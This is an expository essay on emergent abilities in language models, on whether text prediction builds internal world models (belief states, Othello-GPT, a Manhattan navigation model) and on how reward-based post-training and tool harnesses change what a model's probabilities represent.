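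Scores based on single-token answers can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model answers "yes" or "no" and researchers count only the more probable word, a rise in the correct word's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer from wrong to right. The overall score jumps most sharply when many questions are equally hard for the model, because the probabilities of their correct answers then pass 0.5 at about the same model size.

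A commenter named janus had used the same arithmetic under nost's post two years earlier but had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. If a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each token succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in more than a third of attempts. To janus this was a reason to expect sudden gains in what people could do with a model, even if its individual predictions improved gradually. In reply, nost pointed out that writing ordinary prose also takes many tokens but improves smoothly, partly because an odd word seldom ruins a paragraph.

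*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but rises continuously on a finer one. The answer depends on what someone wants to infer. A sum with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to an accountant, so the proportion of completely correct answers is the right measure of usefulness. But it is a poor measure of whether the model has begun to work differently, because the same jump would occur if every token became a little more reliable.

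### Jumps that remain under finer measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the way tasks are scored explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It cites a 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when Du and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. Models of different sizes performed alike if they had the same loss, so a smaller model trained on more text can cross the threshold, as one would expect from Chinchilla.

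A model's overall loss can also fall smoothly even if its abilities appear suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues in which a model learns separate skills, each possibly all at once, and predicting text requires some skills far more often than others. This can produce a power law. Suppose the model learns the most useful skills first, and skill number k reduces the loss by 1/k². The loss still to be removed is then about 0.095 after 10 skills, 0.049 after 20 and 0.025 after 40, so it roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, even though the model learned each skill suddenly. The hundredth skill removes only 0.0001, too little to notice on a graph of the total loss.

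If this theory is right, researchers should find jumps by following individual examples instead of the average. A 2026 method called POLCA does this within a single training run by breaking down the changes in loss on each example and grouping examples whose losses change together. Barez and colleagues report that some groups corresponded to concepts the model learned abruptly, with no matching event in the average loss. These jumps happened during training, not between finished models of different sizes, but scoring whole answers as right or wrong can't have produced them.

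*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* claims a similar transition in a network with only 3.6 million parameters. As the network learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time, its output changed quickly from fragments to recognisable words, while the loss showed no such change. This evidence is weaker because one measure was the number of correctly spelled words. A word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so this measure has a milder form of the p^10 problem.

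### Gradual mechanisms behind a sudden result

Sudden jumps in ability are best understood in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 7 = 4 on a twelve-hour clock. Such a network soon gets every sum in its training data right but does little better than chance on other sums. After much more training, its accuracy on the other sums suddenly rises. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

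In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. It represents numbers as rotations and combines them using trigonometry. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4. Nanda and colleagues then measured this mechanism at earlier stages of training and found that it had grown gradually during the long period in which accuracy on new sums barely changed. Accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete and training had removed the memorised answers.

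Accuracy therefore jumped even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result for induction heads, which seem to form abruptly in full models. In controlled experiments, many heads gradually took on the copying behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. They caution that grokking experiments use much smaller datasets and many more passes through them than language model training does, so the numerical findings may not apply to language models.

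All-or-nothing scores can create false jumps in ability, and so can chance differences between training runs. Researchers can check for chance by repeating the training with different random starting parameters and a different order of text. A 2025 study that did this found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. These differences matter when comparing large models, because developers can rarely afford to train one more than once. Suppose the chance that a run acquires some method is 10 per cent at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 90 per cent at the largest. With one run at each size, the method will probably seem to appear at a clear threshold. With a hundred runs at each size, the average score would rise gradually even though each run either had the method or lacked it, so averaging can hide real jumps.

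### Suddenness and kind

A model's performance can jump without the model changing in kind. A counting model that uses the three previous tokens can't connect "keys" with the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." A counting model that uses the four previous tokens can make the connection if its corpus contains "keys to the cabinet are". One more token of context abruptly improves performance on this sentence, but both models look up a count in the same way.

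Nor does a gradual change have to leave the kind unchanged. At the start of the plateau, the clock-arithmetic network relied on memorised sums, and by the end it calculated new ones. Nanda and colleagues found no moment at which one mechanism replaced the other. By the criterion of the route to the probabilities, the early and late networks still differ in kind, because a rule that looks up stored sums describes the first and fails for the second. (Anderson's series of molecules likewise reached a new concept by gradual steps.)

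Resolving the dispute over graphs therefore wouldn't settle whether GPT-3 is a new kind of system. For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in scores isn't enough to show emergence. There must also be a shorter description of the model that still predicts what it does. Researchers could find such a description even for a model whose scores had risen smoothly.

Suddenness matters more for forecasting. Developers who test a small model for a dangerous ability and find nothing would like to know whether a larger one will have it. Wei and colleagues' definition implies that they can't find out by extrapolating, but this is too pessimistic for at least some abilities. Barez and colleagues describe a method from 2024 that trains small models further on the relevant task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. By measuring how far the threshold moves with different amounts of extra training,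 researchers could predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. An ability can therefore appear suddenly and still be predictable. Signs inside a network might give earlier warning, but nearly all the evidence for that comes from researchers who already knew which ability had appeared and then looked back for early signs of it.

### Two early forecasts

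Before most of this research existed, the essayist Gwern Branwen made the optimistic case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have a suitable general design, training ever larger networks on more data is enough to produce more sophisticated behaviour.

The essay's main argument is that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words go together. At about 2 bits per character, n-gram models begin to fall behind because they can't keep track of things like open brackets. After that, the mistakes that matter add very little to the average loss. In a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, guessing between "he" and "she" instead of predicting the right pronoun with certainty adds one bit, or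 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. The essay estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits per character, and that closing the remaining gap would require logic, common sense and an understanding of people's motives.

The essay extrapolated GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to about 1.24 for a successor trained with a thousand times the computation. On what such a model would learn, it said "I don't know." It also claimed that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was only about a quarter. This mistake doesn't affect the argument about what small reductions in loss can mean.

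In a forecast a year later, nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly models would gain them. In nost's view, larger models mainly made existing abilities more reliable, and future ones would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that improvement would lead to little.

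One reason was that training on loss rewards a model most for fixing its worst predictions. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.11 reduces the loss on it by 2.4 nats, whereas raising another's from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces it by only 0.18. A growing model should therefore become passable at everything early and improve slowly after that, without sudden leaps. This argument is sound if partial improvement is possible, but when a skill has several necessary parts, learning the first ones may bring no benefit until the last is in place. In November 2021, nost added a note about preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests. Performance improved smoothly on two tasks and suddenly on two others, at around 100 billion parameters.

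Gwern's forecast has better predicted what language models would achieve. Their gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is hard to reconcile with the view that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Research on scoring, and on mechanisms that develop before their effects become visible, also partly supports nost's description of gradual improvement.

But the later successes don't confirm the strong scaling hypothesis, because developers changed more than scale. They also trained models on human preferences and on answers that had been checked, and let them write long intermediate steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* treats such reasoning models separately and credits their multi-step work to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and to search while answering. Gwern had imagined a much larger model combined with supervised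 learning and a planning system trained on thousands of tasks, including coding, and an editor's note from 2025 comments, "Roughly, yes." That prediction was good, but it wasn't about scale alone. Because more than scale changed, the Olympiad results also don't directly refute nost's claim about what larger models would gain from predicting text.

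## Whether predicting text builds a model of what the text describes

A network that gets better at predicting text may have memorised more patterns, or it may have formed an internal model of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued that it forms such a model in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They recorded the conversation the day after GPT-4's release, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

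### The detective novel

In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective is about to name the criminal, and the next word is the name. To predict that word well, a reader has to have followed the clues. Sutskever concludes that a network that predicts text better also understands it better. He calls text a projection of the world and thinks a network that compresses text well enough has to represent the process that produced it. As evidence, he says that networks trained only on text can report that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He also cites a small recurrent network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, which developed a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable.

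On the opposing view, a network can predict well from "surface statistics". *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes these as a long list of correlations that don't reflect the causes of the text. A network that relies on them should fail when a situation breaks the usual correlations.

A perfect predictor of the novel would need to solve the crime, but a good one could do without solving it. As with the pronoun in the sentence about Janelle, a mistake about the culprit barely affects the average loss. Guessing evenly among eight suspects adds only 3 bits to the total loss for the whole book, so training does very little to favour a network that solves the crime. Even a network that names the culprit correctly may have memorised the book or learned which sort of character usually turns out to be guilty.

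The word "understand" is also ambiguous. A talk about OpenAI transcribed by Stanford eCorner (2023) describes prediction as "the way you operationalize understanding". If understanding means predicting well, Sutskever's conclusion is true by definition, regardless of what is inside the network. Researchers can test the narrower claim that a network trained to predict sequences represents the process that generated them.

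### Updating a belief about a hidden state

Someone who knows exactly how a text is generated must still work out what state the process is in. Suppose a diary has one word for each day, "walk" or "read". The entry is "walk" with probability 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on wet days. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. This is a hidden Markov model whose two hidden states are dry and wet weather.

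A reader's belief state is the probability the reader gives to each hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for updating it as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief state and x is the token just read. The matrix T holds, for each pair of states, the probability of producing x in the first state and then moving to the second. The denominator sums the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities add up to one.

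1. Before the first entry, dry and wet weather each have probability 0.5.
2. The first entry is "walk". The probability of writing "walk" on a dry day and having another dry day next is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a wet day followed by a dry one it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The total for a dry second day is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the same calculation gives 0.13 for a wet one. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.74 and 0.26.
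3. The second entry is also "walk". The totals are now 0.74 × 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.02 = 0.538 for a dry third day and 0.106 for a wet one. Dividing by their sum gives 0.84 and 0.16.

| Entries so far | Next day dry | Next day wet | Probability that the next entry is "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| walk | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| walk, walk | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| read, walk | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

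The last two rows end in the same word but lead to different predictions. A bigram model would give "walk" a probability of 0.64 after both. Longer n-grams come closer, but no fixed n is exactly right, because every earlier entry affects the belief. The belief state captures all those effects in a single number, the probability that the next day is dry.

Two belief states can also give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a digit that is 0 or 1 at random. Suppose a reader starts without knowing the position in the cycle. After "01", the next digit is the random one. After "10", it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, each with probability 1/2. In both cases 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but "00" can follow "01" and can't follow "10". A predictor that kept only its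 probabilities for the next digit would lose that information and do worse one step later.

This gives Sutskever's claim a precise form. An ideal predictor must keep apart any two histories that lead to different futures. But the argument doesn't require it to find the real cause of the text, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. If the diarist's two states were good and bad moods with the same probabilities, the diary would look the same, and so would the best predictor of it. (The octopus faced a similar problem with coconuts.)

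### Belief states inside trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for belief states in the vectors that the layers pass along at each position. With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process, Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Such a pattern would be unlikely to appear in a network by chance.

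They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional vectors to the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared, emerging gradually over training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of vectors.

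A second process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) much better than the distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). This suggests that the network kept more than it needed to predict the next token, since otherwise states with the same next-token probabilities should have similar vectors. The researchers found this structure only after joining the vectors from all the layers, since no single layer contained it.

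The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A belief state for ordinary language would have far more dimensions than a network's vectors, so any network would have to compress it, and the experiments don't show what information would remain. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its belief state.

### Othello-GPT

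A board game has a larger hidden state that researchers can still check exactly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour, and a disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a sequence of tokens such as "A4" and "H6", one for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. It received no rules, no board and no indication that A4 is next to A5. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version after removing all games that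 began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on test games was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes, small separate programs that predict what is on each square from the network's internal vectors. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of a vector's numbers, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network. The nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but the linear ones never got below 20 per cent.

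Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the vectors represents black throughout a game.

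| What the probe looks for | Type of probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in relating the models' features to the board, even without labelled examples.

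### Why altering the board is the better test

A probe can read information that the network never uses. The probe might even work out part of the board itself, since the moves determine the board. A network can also carry some information about the board before any training. When Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes read a network with random parameters, they were wrong on about 26 per cent of squares, while always guessing "empty" would be wrong on 47 per cent.

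Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal vectors during a game until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, without changing the list of moves. If the network predicts moves from its record of the board, its predictions should then fit the altered board. The researchers counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it proposed. Judged against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 such errors, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12.

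They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the study, because the training data can't have contained statistics about what follows an impossible position. The network must apply something like the rules for legal moves to whatever board its vectors represent.

Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours", which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. But they also found that the board record doesn't explain everything, because from about the middle of the game the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Altering the board record still changed the predictions in these positions, and Nanda and colleagues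 suspect that the network uses several methods at once, so it may contain both a model of the board and a collection of shortcuts.

Othello is an unusually favourable case. Every token is a move, the rules have no exceptions, and millions of random games cover situations that people would seldom reach. Keeping an exact record of any one situation does much less to help a network predict ordinary text.

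### The incoherent map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system can make nearly perfect predictions and still have a very poor model of the world. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

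They therefore propose tests that use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The random program fails the second test because it treats all boards alike.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with artificial variations in street length, and a third from random walks. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and probes could apparently read the taxi's location. But when the researchers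 reconstructed a map from the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass above others.

The model trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. It completed 99 per cent of its rides validly when it could follow its own choices, but only 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns. A driver with a correct map would find a new route. The model trained on random walks did much better, completing 74 per cent of rides validly when detours replaced three quarters of its turns, perhaps because its training routes had included more unusual positions.

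### A map that the network uses unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and came to a different conclusion about it. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from its internal vectors with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test the streets, they inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersections became more active. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

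The network uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's encoded position to a place next to the destination, it predicted the turn that would lead from there to the destination. They also found a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant places.

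They attribute the failures to interference. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its vectors, so the patterns for different places overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The network then predicts a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. Removing the interference reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

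Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, but 94 of the pairs failed Vafa and colleagues' test of matching continuations. Failing that test therefore doesn't show that the network represents the wrong intersection where the routes meet. The error may arise later, during a difficult continuation.

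This is good evidence that an incoherent set of outputs can come from a fairly accurate map. It doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who define recovering a map by the routes a model allows. By that definition, the network fails whatever its vectors contain. Their definition is the right one for anyone who wants directions, but the internal map matters more when comparing a transformer with a table of counts, because a table has nothing like it. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers only the random-walk model, so it can't show that the shortest-route model, which handled detours far worse, has an equally good map.

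*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and others, makes a related criticism using orbits. A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample to another. This failure to find the general law is less surprising in view of the diary example, because predicting positions doesn't require knowing the forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that learned something like Kepler's description could predict the next position very well.

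### Intermediate steps in large models

Researchers have no single board or map against which to check a large language model. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have still used circuit tracing to find circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning in these models. Circuit tracing identifies internal features that respond to particular concepts and estimates how they influence one another and the output.

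In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step to reach its answer, although the researchers also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". In another experiment, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

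The rhyme example shows that a model can prepare for a word several tokens ahead even though it outputs one token at a time. But these are selected cases, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received training beyond prediction, so the experiments can't show that prediction alone produced the model's methods.

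Keller and Eisenmann describe failures that suggest gaps in what models learn about the physical world from text. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate inside. Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Later researchers found that models avoided many such mistakes when the story included what the change implied, for instance that the person could see the popcorn. This suggests that the models could follow a character's beliefs but had not inferred that people can see into a transparent bag.

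### When the text has several authors

Text comes from people, who disagree and make mistakes, so a model of what produced a text isn't necessarily a model of what the text describes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) states this as a theorem about ideal prediction. Suppose two authors write equally often, the first always asserts a claim, the second always denies it, and their styles only partly distinguish them. If text in one style comes from the first author with probability 0.8, the best prediction after that text is that the author will assert the claim with probability 0.8. After text in the other style, the probability is 0.2.

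If someone treats these numbers as the model's confidence in the claim, the numbers contradict each other. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the claim is true. A trader could buy the ticket for 20 cents in one style, sell it for 80 cents in the other, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. More data or a larger network wouldn't remove the contradiction, because both numbers are exactly right as predictions of text.

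Dragonevskiy accepts that style in the training text is evidence about the author, so it is rational for a predictor to use it. But when a user chooses how to phrase a question, the phrasing isn't evidence of whether the claim is true, and training that only rewards predicting text doesn't involve comparing answers across phrasings. An ideal predictor can therefore reason well and still fall under the theorem, which shows that its probabilities describe what an author would write. Anyone who wants its estimate of what is true has to get it some other way.

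His measurements give the theorem only limited support. He tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their inconsistency within a single question format was negligible by the criterion he had fixed in advance. He then compared answers to the same question in Russian and English formats, and between 4 and 25 per cent of the propositions allowed a guaranteed profit above 0.25 per unit staked. He cautions that this pattern doesn't test the theorem, because he found it after seeing the results. All four models had also received training beyond prediction, so they don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

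### Hidden states in older models

A defender of continuity can reply that earlier probabilistic models of language had inner models too. Belief states are probabilities over the states of a hidden Markov model, and speech recognisers used hidden Markov models decades before GPT-3. If the best way to predict a sequence is to track the state of its source, a network that does so is just a good probability model.

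This reply is correct about the mathematical type, but defenders of the continuity argument who make it give up their fourth premise, because they accept that a probability model can represent the process behind a sequence. Classifying models by internal representation then puts hidden Markov models with transformers rather than with n-gram tables.

Engineers specified more about the states of hidden Markov models than they do about those of transformers, which learn their own, but this difference is easy to overstate. Pereira's program learned which words belonged in each hidden class, and he fixed only the number of classes and how they were used in the prediction.

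For Othello, that would be a serious limitation. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, black or white, which allows 3^64, or about 3 × 10^30, arrangements. Most can't occur in a legal game, but a hidden Markov model with a separate state for each of the rest would still be far too large to train. An engineer could instead represent each square separately and program the rule for changing colours, but this would supply the knowledge that Othello-GPT had to learn. Othello-GPT's designers chose its layers and the size of its vectors, but built in no information that a board existed. Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that the built-in assumptions of language models in general likewise concern the process of inference and not the subject of the text.

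That ability to find a suitable set of states is a substantial difference from earlier hidden Markov models, but it didn't begin with large models. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and Shai and colleagues' network used vectors of only 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues also cite work in which recurrent networks learned the same belief states, so the ability doesn't depend on attention.

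## What training beyond prediction changes, and what it leaves

Othello-GPT and GPT-3 learned only by predicting sequences. Developers train chatbots further by rewarding some answers over others. This post-training doesn't change the form of the output, but it does change what the probabilities estimate.

### The objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, it usually comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

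Reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best way to maximise it is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

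Here π₀ is the base model, π is the new one, and r(x) is the reward for the text x. The divergence D is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts that the new model writes, and is zero only if the two models agree. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Each text's probability under π* is its base probability times a factor that grows with its reward, divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof, also given in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

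Suppose a base model can give three answers when someone asks for the capital of Australia, and only "Canberra" earns a reward. The base probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00006 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.9999 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

For β = 0.5, the factor for "Canberra" is e², or 7.39, which raises 0.40 to 2.96. The other answers stay at 0.50 and 0.10 because their factor, e⁰, is 1. Dividing all three by their sum, 3.56, gives the probabilities in the table. The objective is then 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the unchanged base model and 0.54 for a model that always answers "Canberra".

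### What the new probabilities are probabilities of

The base model's 0.50 for "Sydney" is an estimate of how often that answer would follow the question in ordinary text. The 0.83 for "Canberra" is not such an estimate, because a developer could change it to 0.64 or 0.9999 by adjusting β, even if what people write stayed the same.

The tuned model still defines a probability distribution over texts, so it has the same mathematical type as its base model and a trigram model. If models are classified by what their probabilities represent, the base model belongs with the trigram model, and the tuned model differs from both.

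Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. One can also picture the base model answering the question many times, and a filter keeping every "Canberra" and a random 13.5 per cent (e⁻²) of the other answers. Of the answers kept, 83 per cent are "Canberra". The tuned probabilities are thus frequencies in an imaginary body of text generated by the base model and filtered according to the reward.

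Although the reward applies to a whole text, it also changes the probability of each token. In the solution, the probability of a next token is its base probability times the average of e^(r/β) over the ways the base model might continue after it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model answers a problem immediately 90 per cent of the time and writes out its working first the other 10 per cent. It is right in 20 per cent of cases when it answers immediately and 80 per cent when it writes out its working. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then with β = 0.5 the probability of beginning with the working rises from 0.10 to 0.23. It rises because the working more often leads to a right answer, even though the working itself is not rewarded.

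Training by reward does not require a neural network. A bigram model trained on "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat" gives each sentence a probability of 1/3. If "the dog sat" receives a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and β is 0.5, its probability rises to 0.79. Training by reward therefore does not in itself separate large language models from earlier ones, though it helps only if the base model already produces some text worth rewarding.

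The formula describes the aim of training better than its results. Developers often leave out the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and that a standard training algorithm already limits each step. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain some regularities, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

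### Traditional language models and deployed systems

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the computational linguist Yoav Goldberg argued that it was no longer a language model in the traditional sense. Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, places GPT-3 close to Shannon's old game of guessing the next letter, because it trained on text that people had written for their own purposes. He lists three later additions:

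- instructions that people wrote for the purpose, such as "summarize this text", each with a good response,
- computer code together with comments that describe it in English,
- reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Goldberg considers the third the least interesting. He thinks the first two connect words with something outside ordinary text, because the word "summarize" always appears with an actual summary, and a comment appears with a program that does what the comment describes. This is his answer to the argument that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. He admits that his answer is "hand-wavy" and that such pairs probably occur in ordinary text too, but he expects models to learn more easily from direct examples.

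The additions Goldberg describes change the probabilities to different degrees. Training on written instructions is still next-token prediction, so the model still estimates frequencies, but in text that people wrote for it. Code with comments can be ordinary text that already existed. Only training by reward produces probabilities that no longer estimate frequencies in any actual text. Goldberg's case for calling ChatGPT something new therefore rests mainly on what its training text contained.

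Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, instead distinguishes a trained predictor from the system a company builds around it. A chat assistant may add its own instructions, a search engine, stored notes about the user and programs the model can call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this surrounding code a harness. It reads the model's output, carries out any action the output specifies, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

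Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin points out that the tools changed the system but left the predictor unchanged. The rest of the system can also affect results when a model works with a person. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed written cases only 2 percentage points better than doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the doctors without it. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy reached 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources.

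A harness also changes the mathematical type of the system, but not of the model. If a session's transcript contains a reply from a database, the database determined those tokens, so the probability of the whole transcript depends on both the model's next-token probabilities and the database's behavior. The model still only gives probabilities for tokens, and it has to write a usable query at the right moment, which a trigram model in the same harness would rarely do.

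Some of these systems now do work that no table of word counts could have done. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them over many rounds. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best-known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. PaperQA2, which finds and reads scientific papers, answered specialist questions with 85.2 per cent precision, compared with 73.8 per cent for researchers who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. These results, like the Olympiad gold medals, are evidence of what the systems can do, but not that the model is a different kind of mathematical object, because every call to it still returns next-token probabilities.

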